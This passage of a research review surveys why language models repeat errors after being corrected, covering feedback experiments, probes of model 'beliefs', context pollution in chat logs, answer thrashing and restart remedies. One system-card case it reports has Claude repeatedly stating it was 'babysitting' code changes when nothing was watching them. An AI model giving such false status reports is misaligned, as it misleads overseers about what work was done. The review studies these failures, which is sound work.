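Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that Claude never solved by the reason for the failure. Depending on the problem set, o4-mini attributed 63 to 100 percent of the failures to the solver not using sound feedback, and most of the others to the feedback itself. Human annotators agreed with 96 percent of its labels in a sample. The categories are not always easy to tell apart, though. In the paper's example of a model resisting feedback, Llama-4-Scout twice named wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution, but the feedback between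 its attempts was long and vague, and never plainly stated that wheat was wrong.

On multiple-choice questions, the solvers could easily have ruled out one option per round, but they often stayed with one or two options even after feedback showed that these were wrong.

The researchers then looked for features that would predict which errors persisted:

- Confidence, which they measured as the average probability of the tokens in the first answer, did not predict how much a model improved. This average covers the whole answer, so it could miss a strong preference for one wrong number.
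- Familiarity made no consistent difference. Llama-3.3 was no more or less stubborn about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
- Problems that needed more steps of reasoning were not noticeably more prone to persistent errors.
- Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone could not explain the failures.

Researchers also tried to force the Llama-4 models away from their old answers. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but barely more accurate, because there were many more wrong answers than right ones. A stricter method worked better. The model generated 25 answers, and the software discarded any that had already failed and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but still fell short of the target. Blocking the old errors must therefore have turned some into correct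 answers and others into new errors.

The failed attempts always stayed in the context, so these experiments can't show whether the model copied its error or derived it again. Two other studies support different explanations. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) compared ordinary feedback with a method that deletes the wrong passage from the model's answer and lets the model continue from there. Deletion worked better even when the feedback identified the error without explaining how to fix it, which suggests that the old text had been interfering with the correction.

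*Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 wrong trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B kept when asked again. Starting a fresh chat with only the original question fixed none of them, so these errors did not depend on the earlier answer. Putting the right answer in the context fixed 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording. The model could also give up an answer without having a better one. When the user invited it to abstain if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94 percent of the questions, and every answer it still gave was wrong.

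The two results are compatible if removing an old answer helps only when the model can find a better one in the feedback or its own knowledge.

### Repeated errors and new errors

The five models in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, which counts old and new errors separately, answered 2,511 mathematics problems with a definite solution and 2,600 that lacked one, for example because a quantity made no sense. The user then questioned each answer in one of three ways:

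- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that 96 is correct?", with the model's own answer in place of 96
- "Shouldn't it be 36?", with the same number every time

The next table covers the problems without a solution, because the models made far more mistakes on these. A first answer counted as wrong if it gave a number, and as corrected if the model then withdrew the number. The ranges show the results across the different ways of questioning the answer.

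| Model | Kept the old wrong answer | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73–77% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 77–92% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43–48% | 13–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 44–51% | 45–52% |
| Mistral-7B | about 40% when the user did not suggest 36 | about 20–30% |

The suggestion of 36 caused many of the new errors. Claude's correction rate was lowest after it, and 56 percent of Mistral's wrong answers became different wrong answers. On the problems without a solution, Claude gave 36 as the answer 1,127 times. A model could similarly repeat a fix for `skip_blank` that a user proposes from memory, whether or not the fix works.

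A high correction rate does not always mean that a model recognizes its errors. On solvable problems, DeepSeek corrected 62 to 70 percent of its wrong answers, more than GPT-4o, Phi-4 or Claude. But it also abandoned 31 to 43 percent of its right answers, compared with about 2 percent for Claude. DeepSeek seems to have changed its answers readily whether or not they were wrong. Claude's correction figures are less reliable because it made only about 50 mistakes on these problems.

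A model that repeats `skip_blank` may have copied the earlier argument or derived it again, but copying can't explain a new wrong argument such as `drop_empty`. A study that counts only whether the second answer is correct would treat the repeated error and the new one as the same failure.

Even models that write code well differ widely in how often they repeat a failed answer exactly. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models feedback after each failed attempt at a programming problem. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48 percent of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Other revisions changed the code without addressing the feedback, or addressed it but broke something that had worked.

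The ability to use feedback also differed from the ability to solve a problem unaided. On one set of programming problems, the gap between the best and worst models was 10.8 points when they made five independent attempts, and 51.7 points when they made up to five attempts with details of the failed tests.

### What the model treats as true

A model may also have the knowledge it needs and fail to use it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. When a model gave a wrong name, they asked it separately where that person was born. They kept the wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted, put each one back in the model's context, and let the model continue.

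The models rarely took these answers back. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 25 percent of them on one set of questions and 15 percent on another, and the other two models retracted between 1.5 and 13 percent. This was partly because the replies ended too soon. On the first set, Llama stopped immediately after the name in 74 percent of cases. Adding the word "is", so that it had to continue the sentence, raised its retraction rate from 26 to 57 percent. On the second set, adding the word made almost no difference.

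Yang and Jia then examined the models' internal activity. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish right from wrong answers to other trivia questions, and used the probes' scores as a measure of what the model "believed". The scores corresponded more closely to whether a model retracted an answer than to whether the answer was correct. They were high for answers that a model let stand, including wrong ones, and low for answers that it retracted, including correct ones.

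To test for cause and effect, the researchers found a direction in the network's activity by subtracting the average activity for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Pushing a model's activity towards "wrong" just after it answered made it retract more than 70 percent of all answers. Pushing the other way reduced retractions to almost none. But the push did not make the models better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In one test, Llama retracted 97 percent of its wrong answers, but half of the answers it retracted were right. Further training on examples of retraction worked better, as the models retracted more wrong answers and still kept the right ones.

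No user objected in these experiments. In the running example, the objection makes an apology likely, so the model could apologize while its internal activity still marked `skip_blank` as correct. That might explain why the model apologizes and then repeats the error in its code, but nobody seems to have tested this by running such a probe before and after a user's correction.

### False claims that outlast their withdrawal

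If the problem were that models resist admitting their own errors, it should disappear when the user admits to being wrong instead. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) studied conversations in which the user argued three times for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, more insistently each time, and then withdrew the claim. The study tested seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of 500 questions, for 14 combinations of model and question set.

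Shnaidman measured how much of the claim's influence remained:

gap = P(wrong answer after the withdrawal) − P(wrong answer in a clean context).

The wrong answer had an average probability of 0.10 in a clean context and 0.40 after the user had told the model to ignore the claim. The models still ranked the wrong answer first on 41 percent of the questions.

The table shows how many of the 14 combinations returned to their clean behaviour after different attempts at repair.

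| Attempt at repair | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier claim | 2 |
| User admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| System message warns against unsupported claims | 2 |
| User asks the model to verify the options first | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Restated question replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Conversation deleted | 14 |

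Recovery required a close match on five measures, so the low counts understate how well the verbal repairs worked. On one set of questions, telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the claim made the wrong answer less likely than it had been at the start, but this still counted as a failure to recover. Deletion predictably succeeded, since it gives the model the same prompt as the clean context.

In five combinations with large gaps, removing the most insistent of the three claims reduced the average gap from 0.46 to 0.41, and removing the two most insistent reduced it to 0.28. The gap disappeared only when all three were removed. Adding trusted evidence while keeping the whole conversation also raised accuracy from 37 to 93 percent, but that evidence came from the answer key, so it was close to telling the model the answer.

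The models had often adopted the wrong answer while the user was arguing for it, and those replies stayed in the context too. Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate the influence of the user's claims from that of the model's own answers. It does show that saying plainly that something is wrong can leave much of its influence intact.

### Does quoting the error strengthen it?

An apology such as "You're right, `skip_blank` is not a valid argument" may make `skip_blank` more likely to appear in the code that follows, because it repeats the name. This is an inference from the repetition experiments. Direct tests have been small and informal, and their results varied by model.

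More careful studies offer indirect support. In a side experiment, Shnaidman mentioned the wrong answer once before the question, without arguing for it, and varied how the message described that answer. Every version ended with the same instruction to ignore earlier preferences and answer from factual knowledge.

| Earlier mention of the wrong answer | Average probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
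| None | 9.9% |
| A previous user claimed it, and the claim is not evidence | 14.7% |
| It is unsupported or incorrect | 17.3% |
| Some people mention it | 26.5% |

Calling the answer incorrect did less harm than mentioning it neutrally, so the models took some account of the denial, but they would have done better if nobody had mentioned the answer at all.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* found a similar effect within a single message, where the model had no earlier reply to copy. When the message proposed a change to the task and then rejected it, average accuracy across eight models fell from 91.7 to 84.2 percent. Accuracy on mathematics problems also fell for recent commercial models, from 95.2 to 84.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 95.2 to 89.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

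In both studies, the wrong content came from someone other than the model and was usually something the model would not have chosen. `skip_blank` is different if it was the model's first choice. Gumaan's games study suggests that recording a likely error can make it less likely, and an apology might do the same.

Other results suggest that quoting an error does little extra harm. GPT-4o, Phi-4 and DeepSeek kept their wrong answers about as often when the user repeated the answer ("Are you sure that 96 is correct?") as when the user asked only "Are you sure?" Mistral corrected its mistakes on solvable problems most often when the user quoted them. In Gumaan's tool-calling study, error messages that echoed the failed call clearly increased repetition in only one of two models. The corrections in the video study all quoted the wrong answer, so they can't show what difference quoting it made.

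An apology that names the argument may also have little effect because the name is already in the conversation, and each further copy eventually raises the probability of repeating it by less. Researchers could test this directly by taking the same conversation, writing one apology that names the argument and another that says only "You're right, that argument doesn't exist", and comparing the probability of `skip_blank` when the model reaches the call to `load_table`.

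## What logs and reported cases from deployed systems show

Most of the evidence so far comes from conversations that researchers wrote or edited. It shows that an earlier error can cause a later one, but not how often this happens in everyday use.

Huang and colleagues tried to count such cases. They use the term context pollution for errors, inventions or habits from a model's earlier replies that carry over into later ones. They took 150 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and had GPT-5.2 write new replies to the users' messages. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then read each reply after the first and judged whether earlier replies had made it worse.

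Haiku flagged 104 of 729 replies (14 percent), and 59 of the 150 conversations (39 percent) contained at least one flagged reply. The table shows how Haiku sorted these replies. The category counts add up to 103, one fewer than the reported total.

| Type of pollution | Replies | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | 39 | A story, assumption or task structure that doesn't fit the user's latest message |
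| Code carryover | 30 | Incorrect code, or syntax from a language the user no longer wants |
| Factual hallucination carryover | 27 | A false fact from an earlier reply |
| Reasoning trace carryover | 6 | Wordy reasoning or habits of style |
| Formula carryover | 1 | A formula that the model now uses wrongly |

Qwen3-4B repeated a false fact across turns. It listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, although adults narrate both, and repeated the two titles in an abstract it wrote one turn later. The same model also repeated a habit. While reasoning about a program for storing recipes, it produced about 30 items beginning with "Also", and two turns later it produced more than 50.

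The flagged replies tended to occur in the same conversations. Each conversation supplied about five replies, so if Haiku's flags had been spread randomly across replies, roughly half of the conversations would have contained a flagged reply. Pollution in one reply may make it more likely in the next, as the experiments on self-conditioning would suggest, but some conversations may also be harder than others.

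Huang and colleagues kept only conversations of five to ten rounds, and many people stop after one or two, so the 14 percent figure doesn't apply to all chats.

### How many were failed corrections

Intent override is a broader category than the apologize-then-repeat loop. It covers any case where the model sticks to its earlier reply when the user's latest message calls for something else, whether the user has corrected the model or just moved on. In one conversation, a user asked how to call a function inside another function in Python, received a tutorial and then wrote "Reflect on your response". Qwen3-4B wrote the tutorial again. It failed to follow the instruction, but the user had not pointed out an error.

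The other categories can also include failed corrections. One example of code carryover closely resembles `skip_blank`. A user wanted to draw a chart in an Android app with the Vico library, and GPT-5.2 wrote code that imported functions from package paths beginning with `compose.m3`, which do not exist in the library. The user replied that this was "actually not right" and showed how to call the chart function. GPT-5.2 replied "You're right" and changed `barChart` to `columnChart`, as the user had shown, but it kept the `compose.m3` paths, which were still there a turn later.

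When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with a placeholder, GPT-5.2 wrote the correct paths. Since it could produce the right answer, copying explains the repeated error better than re-derivation does, although one reply from each version is weak evidence. The user's sample code showed the chart call without any import lines, so GPT-5.2 corrected only the part that the user had spelled out.

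The bug in the t-SNE code is similar, except that the user wasn't correcting anything. GPT-5.2 reused a distance measure from its UMAP code and added a comment that the measure "works well for binary vectors".

The failure rate of corrections can't be calculated from these examples, because the researchers did not count the corrections. The 39 cases of intent override make up 5 percent of the replies, but some of them may not have followed a correction. The researchers found that 30.5 percent of users' later messages gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, but this group includes requests to make a text shorter or an opening more inviting, as well as corrections.

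### What the judge could not see

Haiku could detect that two replies shared an error, but could not determine whether the first had caused the second. In one example, a user asked for a summary of a paper on Cash for Clunkers, an American scheme that paid people to trade in old cars. GPT-5.2 credited the paper to three economists who had not written it. Huang and colleagues attributed the error to an earlier reply because GPT-5.2 had probably drawn on those economists' work when writing it, but this explanation is a guess. GPT-5.2 named no authors when the earlier replies were missing, but it might have named the same three in another attempt.

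GPT-5.2 may also have been continuing another model's mistakes. By default, the study kept the logged replies, which GPT-4 models had written, and the paper's wording suggests that the count followed this default. Using GPT-5.2's own replies would have created a different problem, because the users had written their objections in response to GPT-4.

The researchers tested whether the content of the earlier replies caused the pollution, or just the length of the conversation. They took the 96 flagged replies in the three largest categories and replaced everything the assistant had said before them with unrelated text of the same length, using random Python for the code cases and Wikipedia passages for the others. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Haiku found no pollution in any of the 96 new replies.

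This result is weaker than it sounds, because pollution has to come from an earlier reply and a random Wikipedia passage contains no relevant error to carry over. If the `skip_blank` conversation had been one of the 96, GPT-5.2 could have written `skip_blank=True` again even with Wikipedia text in place of its first answer. Haiku would have had no earlier `skip_blank` to compare it with, so the test would have counted a re-derived error as a success.

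Some of the flags would probably have disappeared anyway, because Haiku's average confidence in them was about 0.75 and GPT-5.2 can answer differently each time. Rerunning GPT-5.2 with the original history would show how many of the 96 flags were stable. The test does show that Haiku wasn't flagging replies just because the conversation was long.

In one of these conversations, GPT-5.2 flagged the filler and apologized, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies." It had not written any of that text, so its apology, like Copilot's, was for something it had not done in that conversation.

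### Full, shortened and missing histories

Huang and colleagues also tested whether models need their earlier replies, using 350 real conversations and four models: Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Each model answered the same messages with the full history and with several reduced versions of it. GPT-5 compared the answers in pairs for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74.

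The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one, or better. Small losses count as "about as well".

| What the model received | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange and the new message | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
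| Only the new message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The summaries worked well partly because they stopped models from reworking old material. In one conversation, a user asked for a function that divides the text in a table into segments, and later for a different function that splits a single piece of text. The model returned a variation on the first function when it had the full history, but wrote the function the user wanted when it had summaries instead. A summary records that a request was handled but leaves out most of the text that the model could copy. Gumaan's short descriptions of failed calls may have reduced repetition for the same reason.

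The good results for the previous exchange are weak evidence about corrections, because users usually object to the reply they have just received, and this method leaves that reply in the context.

Removing all the model's earlier replies did more harm when the user's message depended on them. When the user was following up on something, GPT-5.2's responses without the earlier replies won only about 30 percent of comparisons against its responses with the full history. When the user asked a self-contained question, as in 36.4 percent of later messages, the two did about equally well. A correction is usually a follow-up. For example, one user wrote "The second one is not working" about a reference the model had supplied, and without the earlier replies, the model has no way to identify which reference to replace.

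The results also depended on which model wrote the replies in the history. The comparisons in the table used recorded replies, mostly from GPT-4 and other leading commercial models. When the histories contained each model's own replies instead, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B did better if those replies were left out. Smaller models probably make more mistakes, so their own replies are less worth keeping.

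Huang and colleagues also gave the models 103 of Laban and colleagues' mathematics problems, one piece at a time. Accuracy partly recovered when they removed the models' earlier replies. One problem asks how much John earns from planks he cuts from an 80-foot tree. Given only the height, Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It used that volume in every later step and arrived at $97.80. When its earlier replies were removed, it did not use the volume and gave the right answer, $96.

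### Corrections that failed in coding sessions

In one WildChat log, GPT-4 was helping a user write a genetic algorithm, a program that improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. The first six turns went well. Then the user noticed that the population, which should have stayed at 10, sometimes came out as 5 or 7. GPT-4's first fix reduced it to 2, its second raised it to 8, and its third brought it back to 2. The user then gave up and asked for a summary to paste into a new conversation.

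The first and third fixes contained different formulas but the same mistake. The first calculated the number of offspring as 10 × 0.2 and the third as 10 − 8, both of which equal 2. The last line then replaced the whole population with the offspring, discarding the eight selected parents. Huang and colleagues argue that the broken code in the context kept GPT-4 from rethinking the problem. That is plausible, but the log doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have made the same mistake in a fresh conversation.

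Similar failures occur with much newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes five shortcomings that staff flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. Three are labelled "Ignored correction", meaning the model repeated a behaviour despite a correction already in place.

In one of these sessions, an engineer was changing the code that decides which users can access which models. Claude suggested using an existing function, called `list_allowed()` in the card. The engineer objected that the function only interprets a set of permissions, which something else has to assemble first. Claude read the source code and agreed. About 40 turns later, it was still offering the function as a solution. When the engineer questioned this, Claude wrote "I keep waving at [list_allowed()] as if it's the answer", but soon relied on the function again.

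Claude had checked the facts in this case, so the repetition didn't come from a lack of information. The function sounds right for the job, so Claude may have arrived at it anew each time. Claude may instead have repeated the name because it appeared in several earlier messages, including those in which Claude admitted that the function was the wrong choice. The transcript fits both explanations.

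In another session, an engineer asked Claude to watch several proposed code changes and repair any that failed automatic tests. Claude kept reporting that it was "babysitting" the changes when nothing was watching them. After the second correction, it wrote itself a rule about this in a notes file, then broke the rule several times. At turn 1525 it explained in detail what it had been doing wrong, and at turn 1526 it wrote a status line almost identical to the one from turn 1384.

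The matching lines look like copying, but there were problems beyond the text. The helper programs Claude started did stop after a single exchange, and Claude later checked the changes through the wrong interface. Claude could have reported all this accurately and still missed the failures.

Anthropic chose these sessions to show where Opus 4.8 falls short of human researchers, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The third session with the label is also a weaker example, because the printed part shows Claude making a false assumption and correcting it after the user asks about it.

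Some models may be better at acting on corrections. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that testers saw it follow through on correcting a kind of mistake that earlier versions would "acknowledge and then immediately repeat". This doesn't contradict the account of Opus 4.8, which came out later but is less capable. Anthropic presents the testers' informal impressions as illustrations, not measurements.

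### What a single transcript cannot establish

*AI False Correction Loop*, a user's post on the Motley Fool's discussion site, relays a report about an unidentified "Model Z". A researcher asked the model about a scientific paper that it had never seen and could not retrieve, and it invented section titles, page references and quotations. The researcher corrected it several times and supplied a link to the paper or excerpts from it. The model apologized and said it had now read the real document. The report calls this the False-Correction Loop.

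If the model couldn't open the link, the correction gave it no new information about the paper. Any further details would also have been invented, whether or not the old ones were still in the context. Inventing a different title would be a new error, while falsely claiming again to have read the paper would be a repeated one. The excerpts are a better test because they gave the model accurate information to use. But the post is second-hand and lacks the detail needed to separate the two cases.

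Even a complete first-hand transcript leaves several questions open:

- It doesn't show what the model would have written without its earlier answer. Answering that requires another run with the answer removed, and preferably many runs.
- It doesn't show how often the loop happens. People are more likely to post five failed corrections than one that worked.
- It may not show everything the model read. Chat applications can add hidden instructions, summarize old turns or drop them.
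- The repetition may be partly chance, since a likely error can recur several times even if nothing in the conversation encourages it.

A transcript can still be useful as a conversation for other people to edit and rerun, as Huang and colleagues did with Vico.

### Answer thrashing

Researchers have also examined what happens inside the network during one kind of loop, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. The model switches back and forth between two answers, often working out one and writing the other. No user is involved, because the model objects to its own answer while reasoning. Anthropic describes the pattern in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and had also seen it in the previous model, Opus 4.5. The episodes occurred during training, and Anthropic did not see them in ordinary trial use.

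In the card's example, Opus 4.6 is calculating a triangle's area, S. It reaches −(1/2)S = −12, which gives S = 24, but writes 48. It checks the multiplication, gets 24 and then gives 48 as its final answer. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident," apologizes for the confusion, writes 48 again, and objects in capital letters. Eventually it writes that "a demon has possessed me" and considers accepting 48. Its submitted solution derives S = 24 correctly, then gives the area as 48.

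The probable cause is an error in the training data. The stored answer to this problem was 48, and during reinforcement learning the model received a higher reward when its answer matched the stored one. Training had apparently taught the model to answer 48, while its written reasoning led to 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect stored answers.

Measurements of the network support this explanation. Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. The graph linked the written "48" to a feature that promotes 48 and was already active in the problem statement. The researchers also applied an activation oracle, which describes a network's activity in words, to a token in the problem statement. Its output described a classic geometry problem and included the words "the standard answer is 48".

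That feature was active before the model had written any answer, so copying can't explain it. The weights connected the problem itself with 48, which makes the first 48 an especially clear case of re-derivation. Deleting the failed attempts would not have removed the cause of that first 48.

Copying may still have helped keep the loop going. By the time the model reached its final answer, 48 appeared many times in the context, often in sentences that rejected it. The attribution graph shows that the memorized answer contributed, but not how much the repetitions added. Researchers could test this by removing the earlier 48s from the transcript and measuring how likely the model is to write 48 at the end.

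A model may also submit a wrong answer when the right one is already in its context. In this example, Opus 4.6 had derived 24 several times and still submitted 48.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that answer thrashing occurs in about 0.01 percent of transcripts and that it was around 70 percent less frequent than in the training of Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 would have been roughly 0.03 percent. In most cases the model recovered and completed its task, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer.

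The later card also reports thrashing with variable names in code, not just with answers to problems, so Anthropic now suggests that memorized sequences in general can cause it. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page that summarizes the card, describes two of the examples. In one, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" although it had concluded that the answer was 405 or 810. In the other, it tried to write the name `UseDefaultIfEmpty` and kept producing `UseFieldNameByDefault`.

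The second example resembles the `skip_blank` error. If training had made `skip_blank` the usual continuation after a call like `load_table("sales.csv",`, a model could agree that the argument doesn't exist, plan to leave it out, and write it anyway. Starting a new conversation would not help much with such an error. But thrashing is far too rare to explain most of the repeated errors users see, and many of those errors involve no visible conflict between the model's reasoning and its answer.

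Anthropic also looked at internal representations of emotions in 40 examples of thrashing. The representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the loop and returned to normal when it recovered. This does not show that stubbornness caused the repetition. According to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card, such representations can influence behaviour but also respond to a text's wording and context.

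It is unclear whether the pattern continued in later models, as the Opus 4.8 card does not mention answer thrashing in its account of behaviour during training. The card does describe long stretches of indecision, which were more common than in earlier models for much of training but became rarer by the end. In one transcript, the model repeatedly declares a decision about `localhost` addresses final and then reopens it. This differs from answer thrashing, in which the model decides on one answer but writes another.

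The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a section on behaviour during training but has no heading for answer thrashing. Thrashing may have become rarer, or Anthropic may have stopped treating it as a separate topic.

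## Which remedies stop the repetition

Removing a wrong answer from the context should help if that answer causes the next one, but it should make no difference if the model would derive the same error from the question alone. A remedy can therefore test a proposed cause, provided we know what it removes from the context and what it leaves in.

### The case for a clean restart

A clean restart is a new attempt with the failed one removed from the context. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic advises users who have corrected the same mistake twice without success to clear the conversation and write a better prompt that includes what they have learned. Anthropic says that this "almost always outperforms a long session with accumulated corrections", but gives no figures. Because the advice involves both removing the failed attempts and adding information, a success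 would not show which change helped.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, makes the case mathematically. An agent has to complete T steps, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. If each step has an error rate of ε, the attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^T. Yang gives the first attempt an error rate of ε₀, and every attempt after a failure a higher rate, ε₁, because the failure is still in the context. If p₀ and p₁ are the resulting chances of success, the chance of succeeding within K attempts is

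P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

Suppose an agent has a ten-step task and gets each step wrong 5 percent of the time on its first attempt and 20 percent of the time after a failed attempt. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and each later attempt succeeds with probability 0.80¹⁰, or 0.11. All three attempts fail with probability 0.40 × 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.32, so the agent succeeds within three attempts 68 percent of the time. If it cleared its context after each failure and the attempts were independent, it would succeed 94 percent of the time.

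Yang proves that clearing the context always helps in this model, but only by assuming that a failure raises the error rate, which is the point in dispute. If a correction lowered the error rate, the same formula would show that keeping the correction in the context is better.

Yang tested the model on results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the company's coding agent solved 76.1 percent of them on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1 percent chance of solving any given issue, would have solved 98.6 percent. Yang attributes the 17.4-point gap to contamination by failed attempts and calculates that a failure makes an error at each step 7.1 times as likely.

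The model's almost perfect match with the data was nearly guaranteed, because Yang used the 81.2 percent figure to calculate p₁ and then compared the formula with that same figure. The factor of 7.1 also depends on the assumption that each task takes eight steps. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts" without saying whether the failed attempts stayed in the context.

Differences in difficulty between issues could produce the same numbers. Suppose an agent always solves 69.3 percent of the issues, solves 13.6 percent of them half the time and never solves the other 17.1 percent. If its attempts were fully independent, it would solve 76.1 percent on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. Yang's figures for two other agents show how large this effect can be.

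| Agent | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within several attempts | Prediction if all issues were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent (3 attempts) | 76.1% | 81.2% | 98.6% |
| USEagent (5 attempts) | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% |
| OpenHands (5 attempts) | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

USEagent and OpenHands started afresh on each attempt, so a failed attempt could not have contaminated the next, yet they fell even further short of the prediction. Yang attributes their shortfall to differences in difficulty and treats this as a separate problem. The same differences could explain Verdent's shortfall, so the fit is not evidence of contamination.

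In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) compared restarting with continued debugging. They gave nine models six attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. In one version, the models kept debugging in the same conversation. In the others, the software cleared the conversation and gave the model the original problem again once the expected benefit of further debugging had fallen by 50 or 80 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, this meant restarting after one or two attempts.

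Restarting at the 80 percent point raised accuracy in all nine models. Restarting at the 50 percent point raised it in seven and lowered it by about one problem in each of the other two. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, rising from 72.6 to 82.3 percent with the earlier restart, but several models gained only a problem or two. Adnan and Kuhn timed the restarts using results from the same exercises, so the gains might be smaller on new ones.

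This is better evidence for restarting than Yang's fit, because both versions used the same problems and the same number of attempts. The gains also imply that the models wrote different programs after the restart, since the same program would have failed again.

### When a restart does not help

In Gumaan's tool-calling experiment, deleting the failed step made exact repeats far more common, because greedy decoding produced the same call from the same context.

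Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested a partial restart with sampling. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna four difficult issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and allowed it 60 steps per attempt. The agent often wrote three invalid tool calls in a row, which normally ended the attempt. In the modified version, the harness instead discarded the conversation, gave a fresh copy of the model the original issue and a summary of the changed files, and let it use the remaining steps.

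| Result of 20 attempts | Conversation kept | Conversation discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the issue | 1 | 0 |
| Ended after repeated invalid calls | 18 | 0 |
| Ran out of steps | 1 | 20 |
| Average cost | $0.038 | $0.059 |

With a fresh context, the agent continued past the invalid calls, but it solved none of the issues in the extra steps and cost 57 percent more. Its earlier edits remained in the files, so it may have been building on wrong code. The test also had little chance of showing an improvement, because the model had solved only one of the issues, once, in 40 earlier attempts. The result counts against the idea that clearing the conversation is enough, but it doesn't show what a full restart would have done.

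Jain and Vedam used recorded attempts at seven issues to estimate the effect of full restarts. Restarting after 16 of 30 steps would have raised Luna's success rate from 82.9 to 85.1 percent but lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 68.6 to 26.3 percent. DeepSeek often needed more than 16 steps to finish. Luna's whole gain came from one attempt at one issue, and it disappeared when the researchers added 12 more issues. The restarts depended only on the number of steps, not on whether the agent was repeating itself, so the estimates mainly show how much a restart can lower the success rate of an agent that is making slow progress.

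The paper also gives a formula for when restarting pays. Let q be the chance that the current attempt will succeed if it continues, and p the chance that a new one will succeed in the time left. Someone watching the agent restarts a share τ of the attempts that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed. The change in the success rate is

G = (1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p).

Suppose q is 0.5, and the observer restarts 90 percent of the doomed attempts and 10 percent of the others. Then the success rate changes by G = 0.5p − 0.05, where p is the probability that a new attempt succeeds. If p is 0.8, restarting raises the success rate by 35 percentage points. If p is 0, restarting lowers it by 5 points, even though the observer is just as good at spotting failures. Similarly, a user who correctly recognizes a loop gains nothing from a restart if the model will derive the same error again.

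### Making the next attempt different

These results are compatible if a restart helps only when the next attempt can differ from the first, for example through sampling. Suppose `skip_blank` has a probability of 0.7 in the existing conversation and 0.5 in a clean one. If these values stayed constant, the chance that three more attempts would all contain the error would be 34 percent in the existing conversation and 13 percent with clean restarts.

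But if the model was strongly inclined to write `skip_blank` from the start, it might have a 0.95 probability of doing so in a clean context. The chance of three more errors with clean restarts would then be 86 percent, so staying in the conversation would be better. This could happen in practice, because Gumaan found that recording a likely mistake in a game made that mistake less likely, and a restart would discard that benefit too.

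A better prompt changes the probabilities. If it explains that `load_table` always keeps empty rows and that the program must remove them afterwards, the model no longer has to guess. A user who restarts with the original prompt removes the mistake from the chat but also loses the correction. In the earlier trivia experiment, a fresh chat fixed none of the persistent errors, while supplying the right answer fixed most of them.

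The harness can also replace the failed attempt with a short note. This fits Gumaan's conclusion that the context must change after a failure, but not by adding the failed action itself. Notes greatly reduced the probability that models would repeat failures he had constructed. They did not reduce repetition when two small models played complete games and made their own mistakes. In those games, 75 percent of failed moves were exact repeats with a note, compared with 72 percent with the full record.

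Giving the model more detail about its past failures may not be enough either. Jain and Vedam gave Luna a clean copy of the code for each of the four SymPy issues, along with all its failed solutions, clearly labelled as failures. Luna solved none of the issues. But it had only 12 steps for each, and it had never solved any of them that quickly before, so the test was too hard to show whether the failed solutions helped or misled it.

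### Removing only the mistaken part

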